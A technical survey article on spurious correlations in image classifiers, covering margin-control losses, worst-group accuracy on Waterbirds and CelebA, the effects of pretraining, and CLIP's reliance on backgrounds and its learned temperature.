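They test four losses that favor a particular margin, an approach they call *margin control*. One is spectral decoupling. Another, marg-log, adds *λ* log(1 + *m*²), a penalty that grows more slowly than spectral decoupling's. The "stitched" loss is ordinary cross-entropy up to a chosen margin *u*. Above *u*, it is the cross-entropy for a margin of 2*u* − *m*, so a margin above *u* gives the same loss as one equally far below it.

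The "damped" loss applies cross-entropy to a reduced margin,

*m* × (1 − *σ*(*m*/*T*))

where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) and *T* is a constant. As *m* grows, the reduced margin first rises and then falls back towards zero. It peaks at 0.278*T*, which Puli and colleagues describe as the margin that the loss favors. But this is the value after damping. Setting the derivative to zero gives e^(*m*/*T*) × (*m*/*T* − 1) = 1, so the network's actual margin at the peak is about 1.28*T*. With a *T* of 1, the network's softmax gives the true label 78%, whereas a margin of 0.278 would give it 57%.

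On the linear task, the damped loss gave nearly perfect test accuracy and kept the two groups' training losses about equal. A small neural network that did worse than guessing under cross-entropy reached 100% accuracy with margin control. Puli and colleagues point out that spectral decoupling also works on this task, although the gradient starvation theorem doesn't cover it. Equal margins explain its success there better than the original theory does.

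### Gains in worst-group accuracy

Puli and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds and CelebA twice for each method. The first time, they chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images with group labels. The second time, they used the average of the class accuracies, which doesn't require group labels. For comparison, they included Just Train Twice, which trains an ERM network, treats the images this network misclassifies as likely minority images, and gives them more weight in a second round of training.

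| Method | Waterbirds, group labels | Waterbirds, no group labels | CelebA, group labels | CelebA, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8% | 69.1% | 72.8% | 57.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7% | 71.7% | 75.2% | 53.3% |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5% | 78.7% | 81.4% | 70.3% |
| Damped loss | 78.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% | 70.8% |
| Stitched loss | 75.9% | 74.5% | 81.1% | 76.7% |
| Marg-log | 78.2% | 77.9% | 82.8% | 74.2% |

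All four losses beat ERM in every column, so the overall improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Individual comparisons are less certain because there were only two runs. On CelebA with group labels, the two ERM runs had a standard deviation of 9.4 points, more than spectral decoupling's 8.6-point gain. The gains on Waterbirds are large compared with the variation between runs.

Group labels still matter. Without them, spectral decoupling lost 11 points on CelebA and ended up below what ERM had achieved with them.

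Pezeshki and colleagues report a much larger effect on CelebA. Over ten runs, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. Their ERM network had much lower worst-group accuracy than Puli and colleagues' tuned one, which explains part of the difference. They also used a modified penalty, *λ*(*ŷ* − *γ*)²/2, where *ŷ* is the network's output, and tuned *λ* and *γ* separately for each class. Puli and colleagues also used class-specific settings.

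Such settings can do more than equalize margins. A target that favors "blond" moves the boundary so that the classifier labels more people of either gender blond. Accuracy rises for blond men, but average accuracy falls because the classifier mislabels more non-blond people. Some of the gain on CelebA may therefore come from rebalancing the classes.

The best of these results on Waterbirds is still well below the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached by retraining the last layer on balanced groups. But margin control needs no group labels in training and takes no longer than ERM.

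### Why a high learning rate may act similarly

ERM itself can gain 20 points on CelebA from a larger learning rate and weight decay. Puli and colleagues attribute this gain to training becoming too unstable to maximize margins. If they are right, a loss that already controls margins should depend less on these two settings. Consistent with this, margin control did well at every combination they tried, while ERM needed careful tuning.

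In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that high learning rates reduced reliance on shortcuts across many datasets, network types and optimizers. In one dataset, each image shows two handwritten digits side by side. The dimmer digit determines the label, and the brighter one is the shortcut. Networks trained at high rates responded more to the dim digit, while those trained at low rates responded more to the bright one.

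Barsbey and colleagues trace the benefit partly to confident errors on minority images at high learning rates. Such errors can help because confidently misclassified images have the most influence on training. A large step along the shortcut could turn minority training images into confident errors, and the next large step would then sharply reduce the shortcut's weight. With small steps, the network may have time to memorize those images before training on them reduces that weight.

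If this account is right, confidence is harmful in predictions on new images but useful as a training signal. That would be a reason to prefer the logit penalty, which strengthens the signal, to label smoothing, which weakens it.

Weight decay is a less reliable substitute, because it limits the scores but still favors a strong shortcut.

### How confident are the errors that remain?

The gains on Waterbirds and CelebA are in accuracy. The penalties therefore changed the sign of the margin on some minority-group images, which temperature scaling can't do. But accuracy doesn't measure how confident the networks were on the images they still misclassified.

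The most direct measurement comes from Pezeshki and colleagues' colored digits. Their earlier test, in which they removed the digits and left a misleading color, also included a network trained with spectral decoupling:

| Training | Accuracy, color only | Entropy, color only | Accuracy, digit and color |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 9.4% | 0.00 | 23.9% |
| Spectral decoupling | 9.4% | 0.41 | 67.2% |

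Both networks had learned the color, and both were wrong on about 90% of the images that showed nothing but the color. But the penalized network was much less certain. Its entropy of 0.41 nats corresponds to a confidence of about 86%, if it was equally confident on every image. The color matched the label in about 85% of the training images, so the penalty seems to have reduced the network's confidence to roughly what the training frequencies justify.

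When the digit was also present, it could outweigh this weaker color signal, and accuracy nearly tripled. Rescaling can't change the balance between core and shortcut features in this way.

The experiment is limited because Pezeshki and colleagues tuned every method on the test images, and because the color-only images had no core feature. A classifier that misclassifies a complete image could be more or less than 86% confident, depending on how the digit and the color combine.

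Few measurements of this kind exist. For Waterbirds and CelebA, the comparisons above give worst-group accuracy, and the calibration figures in *Change is Hard* combine all groups. Xia and colleagues measured the ranking of errors, but not on minority groups.

Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on blond men in CelebA from 40% to 83%, past the 50% dividing line in Jones and colleagues' theorem. The theorem therefore suggests that a threshold that used to hurt this group should now help, or at least do no harm. But that depends on how the margins are distributed. On Waterbirds, the pattern did not hold even in a group above 50%, because of a long tail of confident errors. A histogram of blond men's margins under spectral decoupling would show whether such a tail remains.

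## Does large-scale pretraining remove the confident errors?

Pretraining means training a network on a large general collection of images before *fine-tuning* it, or training it further, on images for the actual task. Izmailov and colleagues note that most published Waterbirds experiments already start from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining on ImageNet's roughly one million photos is therefore not enough to remove minority-group errors, but much larger collections or other kinds of pretraining might do better.

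### What pretraining can and can't change

A broad pretraining collection shows birds in many settings, so the background predicts the species less reliably than it does in Waterbirds. Pretraining can also give the network good features for recognizing birds before it trains on the biased images. Fine-tuning then needs fewer steps, so engineers can stop before the scores grow very large.

*Change is Hard* separates the probability of a label into three factors:

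P(label | image) = [P(core | label) / P(core)] × [P(shortcut | label, core) / P(shortcut | core)] × P(label)

The three factors are, in order, the evidence from the bird, the extra evidence from the background, and how common the label is. Suppose the two labels are equally common and the background matches the label in 95% of training images. The background then multiplies the odds of the label it usually appears with by 19. If the bird alone favors the true label by only 4 to 1, a classifier that weighs this evidence correctly gets a minority image wrong with 83% confidence. If better features raise the odds from the bird to 100 to 1, the classifier gets the image right with 84% confidence.

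Pretraining can sharpen the first factor, but the factor of 19 comes from the fine-tuning images. If those images are biased, the background still helps predict their labels, so the network can still reduce its training loss by using it.

Web photos also contain shortcuts. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the web. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) averaged CLIP's predictions over images with the same background and found that railway tracks shifted the predictions towards trains, probably because the two often appear together in the training data.

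### Networks pretrained on ImageNet

Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned 78 networks on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA. To find out what the pretrained features already contained, they also applied last-layer retraining, on group-balanced images, to networks they had not fine-tuned. Some of their worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds were:

| Network and approximate size | Pretraining | Pretrained features, balanced last layer | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, then balanced last layer |
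|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 26 million weights | ImageNet | 88.2% | 68.8% | 92.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Large, 198 million | ImageNet-22k | 94.0% | – | 94.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Large, 198 million | ImageNet-22k, then ImageNet | – | 88.9% | 97.2% |

ImageNet-22k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, and ConvNeXt is a modern CNN. The columns with a balanced last layer measure how much information about the bird the features contain. The "ordinary fine-tuning" column shows the results a user without group labels would get. The ResNet-50 had good bird features before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning did much better with ImageNet-22k pretraining.

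The improvement did not carry over to CelebA. The networks with the best average accuracy had worst-group accuracies of 40–50%, and the highest worst-group accuracy was 51%, from a ResNet-101. A ConvNeXt-XLarge, with about eight times as many weights, had better average accuracy (96.2% against 95.45%) but did no better on the worst group. Yet its pretrained features, with no further training on CelebA, gave 88.3% on the worst group when combined with a last layer trained on balanced data. Puli and colleagues reached 72.8% with a ResNet-50 trained by ERM by tuning the learning rate and weight decay, which helped more than pretraining on more data.

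Izmailov and colleagues also tested self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from unlabeled images, usually by giving similar features to altered copies of the same photo. Three such methods, DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, were highly competitive with pretraining on labels, which gave the best results overall. All three used ResNet-50s, so the comparison doesn't show how self-supervised vision transformers behave. Among the wider set of networks, they saw no qualitative difference between transformers and CNNs. In earlier work, a ViT-B/16 transformer (86 million weights) pretrained on ImageNet-22k reached 89.3% on Waterbirds, almost the same as the ConvNeXt-Large.

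### Using low probabilities to correct the last layer

If the features are good and the last layer is at fault, a small correction might be enough. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, use the network's own errors to find one, without group labels. They fine-tune a pretrained ResNet-50 on 80% of the training images and calculate *p*, the probability of the true label, for each of the other 20%. Each of these images gets a weight proportional to

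e^(*γ*(1 − *p*))

where *γ* sets how strongly the method favors images with a low *p*. With *γ* = 8, a minority image with a score of −4 gets about 2,500 times the weight of a majority image with a score of +6.

The method then finds the few directions in feature space along which the weighted images vary most. It learns a correction to the logits that can use only those directions:

| Dataset | Before correction | After correction | Average accuracy after correction |
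|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 90.1% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 82.8% | 95.2% |

The first two columns of figures are worst-group accuracies. On Waterbirds, a version that could change the whole last layer reached 82.0%. The same number of random directions gave 64.7%, worse than no correction, and the directions in which the unweighted images varied most gave 76.6%. The choice of directions therefore mattered as much as limiting their number.

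The method can't add core features that the network lacks. It also relies on low probabilities to identify the right images to upweight, but a CelebA photo with a wrong hair label also gets a large weight. The results are accuracies, so they don't show how confident the corrected network is in its remaining errors.

### CLIP without fine-tuning

CLIP has an image network and a text network, trained so that each photo's vector is close to its caption's. To classify a bird, a user can compare the photo with "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird" and choose the closer match. This is called *zero-shot* classification because it needs no training images for the task. The 95% match between bird and background in the Waterbirds training set can't affect such a classifier, so any reliance on backgrounds must come from pretraining.

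*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) found a clear reliance on backgrounds:

| Bird | Accuracy on water | Accuracy on land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbird | 90.5% | 99.1% |

The worst group, waterbirds on land, has about the same accuracy as it does with a fine-tuned ResNet-50. Landbirds lose fewer points when the background is water, but their error rate rises about tenfold, from 0.9% to 9.5%.

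CLIP's image network seems to represent backgrounds in directions that researchers can identify. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) used a language model to rate, on a five-point scale, how closely each of 4,096 internal directions in a CLIP ViT-L/14 relates to backgrounds or locations. It then switched off every direction rated 3 or higher to make the model more robust on Waterbirds.

### Animals in unusual places

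Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argue that the usual tests target shortcuts in ImageNet and so can miss shortcuts in web data. They built the CounterAnimal dataset from photos on iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife. It covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 "easy" photos on backgrounds where CLIP does well and 5,926 "hard" photos on backgrounds where it does badly. CLIP recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees.

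The models had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet labels. The sizes below are approximate, and those for CLIP include its text network:

| Model | Size | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 151 million | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 428 million | OpenAI's | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 428 million | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
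| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 428 million | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | 2.5 billion | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 198 million | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

More web data alone helped little. Training a ViT-L/14 on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M, which is one-fifth the size, reduced the drop by only 1.6 points. Better-filtered data helped much more, and larger models also tended to have smaller drops. Sarridis and colleagues found no benefit from larger models on CelebA or UrbanCars when the models differed only in size, so the effect of size may depend on the shortcut.

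Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP to these shortcuts. Among models with about 85% accuracy on the easy photos, the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 does lose less accuracy on the hard ones than OpenAI's ViT-L/14. But the researchers chose the easy and hard backgrounds by testing the CLIP ViT-B/32 in the table's first row, which biases the comparison against CLIP and exaggerates that model's own drop. They kept any animal whose accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. With about 130–160 photos per group, chance could produce a gap that size, but it can't explain an average drop of 30 points or the drops in models that weren't used to choose the backgrounds.

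The photos may also differ in more than their backgrounds. A vulture in a tree may be partly hidden or farther away, which would make it harder for every model to recognize. The ImageNet models' drops of 8 to 20 points fit this explanation as well as they fit reliance on backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) likewise argues that, for some models, background reliance alone can't explain the gaps.

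An experiment that changes only the background region avoids part of this problem. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added random noise to the backgrounds of loggerhead turtle photos. Accuracy fell by 54 points for a CLIP ViT-B/32, 31 points for an ImageNet ViT-B/32 and 74 points for an ImageNet ResNet-50. In this one class, CLIP relied on the background more than the ImageNet ViT but less than the ResNet.

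### Why captions don't remove the shortcut

A caption names the object, so learning from captions might seem to direct attention to it. Wang and colleagues prove that it need not. They study a simplified CLIP with linear networks, one core feature and one shortcut that almost always matches the label. In the data, the core feature has an average size of 1 and a variance of *σ*², and the shortcut has an average size of *μ* and a smaller variance of *τ*². If *p* is how often the shortcut matches the label, then for large training sets the error rate on minority images is at least about 1 − Φ(*κ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

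*κ* = (core part − shortcut part) / spread

core part = 1 + *σ*²

shortcut part = 2*μp* − 1

spread = √[(core part)² *σ*² + (shortcut part)² *τ*²]

If a photo's background matches its caption nearly as reliably as the animal does, training a model to match photos to captions rewards using both. With *σ* = 1, *μ* = 3, *τ* = 0.5 and *p* close to 1, the core part is 2 and the shortcut part is 5, which gives an error rate of at least about 83%. The theorem uses a simplified loss with no softmax, so it predicts errors but not how confident the model is in them.

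Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on images of nine kinds of object, each paired with a particular background color in 80% of its images. Continuing to train with captions made the models no more robust than ordinary fine-tuning did, even when the captions also named the background color.

Fine-tuning can make a model rely on a new shortcut, possibly by changing only the last layer. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models by *effective robustness*, which is how well a model does on images without the usual cues, given its accuracy on images that have them. Fitting a linear layer to ImageNet on top of CLIP's frozen image network significantly lowered its effective robustness. Since the features had not changed, the new layer must have given more weight to cues specific to ImageNet. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also reports that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet reduces its robustness.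 *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) reports that fully tuned models tend to become highly specialized, and explores ways to make CLIP more robust without group labels.

### Chat models that accept images

Wang and colleagues also tested two chat models, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, which each connect a CLIP-style image network to a language model with about 7 billion weights. To save computing time, the researchers gave the models only 20 candidate labels per photo. MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell from 48.0% on the easy photos to 39.7% on the hard ones, and LLaVA-1.5's fell from 40.1% to 30.1%.

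These drops of 8 and 10 points are smaller than the 15 points for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, partly because the chat models had fewer correct answers to lose. MiniGPT-4 lost 17% of its correct answers and LLaVA-1.5 lost 25%, compared with 18% for the CLIP model, which had the harder task of choosing among 1,000 labels. Both chat models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, so their accuracies are a poor guide to how today's systems would perform. But newer models could inherit a shortcut from their image network in the same way. If that network represents a vulture in a tree much like some other animal, the language model has little information to correct the mistake.

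### Are Waterbirds and CelebA too easy?

ImageNet-22k has classes for many of the bird species in Waterbirds. A network pretrained on it may do well on Waterbirds because it has already learned those birds, not because it has learned to ignore backgrounds. Izmailov and colleagues therefore advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning, especially after large-scale pretraining.

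This objection weakens the evidence from high scores more than the evidence from low ones. If prior exposure to birds makes Waterbirds easy, CLIP's score of 70.1% on waterbirds on land is even more surprising. The objection also applies less to CelebA, where fine-tuning improved the features of every network Izmailov and colleagues tried.

Tests on images unlike those in ImageNet give lower scores, but for several reasons. Izmailov and colleagues trained networks to classify satellite images into 62 types of land use. Even with a retrained last layer, their best network reached only 50.6% accuracy in the world region where it did worst, but the test images were also taken in later years than the training images. On chest X-rays from CheXpert, Gourabathina and colleagues' fine-tuned ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 41.7%. Their correction raised it to 75.3%, while average accuracy fell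 from 88.6% to 79.6%. *Change is Hard* classifies its version of CheXpert as a case of underrepresented groups and unequal class sizes, not of shortcuts, so a low score there doesn't show that pretraining failed to remove a shortcut.

### CLIP's learned temperature

The size of CLIP's probabilities depends on a temperature that it learns during pretraining. CLIP measures the similarity between an image and a text by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which lies between −1 and 1. It divides each similarity by the temperature to get the logits.

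During pretraining, CLIP has to pick out each image's caption from a batch of 32,768. With a temperature of 1, it would give the correct caption a probability of only 0.02%, even if that caption had a similarity of 1 and every other caption had −1. Training therefore lowers the temperature, which makes confident predictions possible. In OpenAI's models, the temperature started at 0.07 and fell to about 0.01, the lowest value the developers allowed.

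Suppose a photo of a waterbird on land has a similarity of 0.27 with the landbird text and 0.23 with the waterbird text:

| Temperature | Difference between logits | Confidence in "landbird" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 51.0% |
| 0.07 | 0.57 | 63.9% |
| 0.01 | 4 | 98.2% |

The vectors and the wrong answer are the same in every row. A temperature that suits a choice among thousands of captions need not suit a choice between two kinds of bird, so the 98.2% can't be read as a frequency of correct answers. Rewording the labels also changes the similarities, and at this temperature a change of 0.01 in one similarity shifts the odds by a factor of 2.7.

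### How confident are the errors that remain?

Better accuracy after pretraining is compatible with very different confidence in the remaining errors. Suppose a classifier gets three minority images wrong, with margins of −1, −2 and −4. Pretraining could improve the core features for all three birds, or only for the two that the network found easier:

| Case | Margins | Correct | Confidence in the remaining error |
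|---|---|---|---|
| Core part rises by 3 for every bird | +2, +1, −1 | 2 of 3 | 73.1% |
| Core part rises by 3 for the first two birds only | +2, +1, −4 | 2 of 3 | 98.2% |

The second case seems plausible when the pretraining data include some species but not others.

Gourabathina and colleagues report that, before their correction, fine-tuned networks gave wrong labels almost no probability on most images in datasets such as CelebA and Waterbirds. But at the 95th percentile, the probability given to wrong labels was about 40–80%, and in a two-class task anything above 50% is an error. The 5% of images above that point could be mostly minority images, which make up 5% of the Waterbirds training set, but the figures aren't broken down by group. Some of the errors could also be far more confident, because the 95th percentile gives only the lowest probability in that 5%.

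*From What to How* (2025) measured how well CLIP's score for a label separates images of the true class from misleading ones, such as images that contain only a cue associated with the class. Larger CLIP models separated them better. CLIP also handled spurious visual cues better than linear classifiers did, though it did worse on ambiguous names, such as "crane", and on images containing text. The test compares different images' scores for one label, so it doesn't measure whether a model's wrong predictions rank below its correct ones in confidence, which is what a confidence threshold depends on.

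A result on spiders and crabs suggests that large-scale pretraining doesn't always remove the confident errors. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) reports that zero-shot CLIP correctly classified about 42% of spiders photographed against a beach. If the symmetry conditions of Jones and colleagues' theorem hold, a stricter confidence threshold therefore can't improve accuracy on these spiders and may lower it, whatever temperature CLIP uses.
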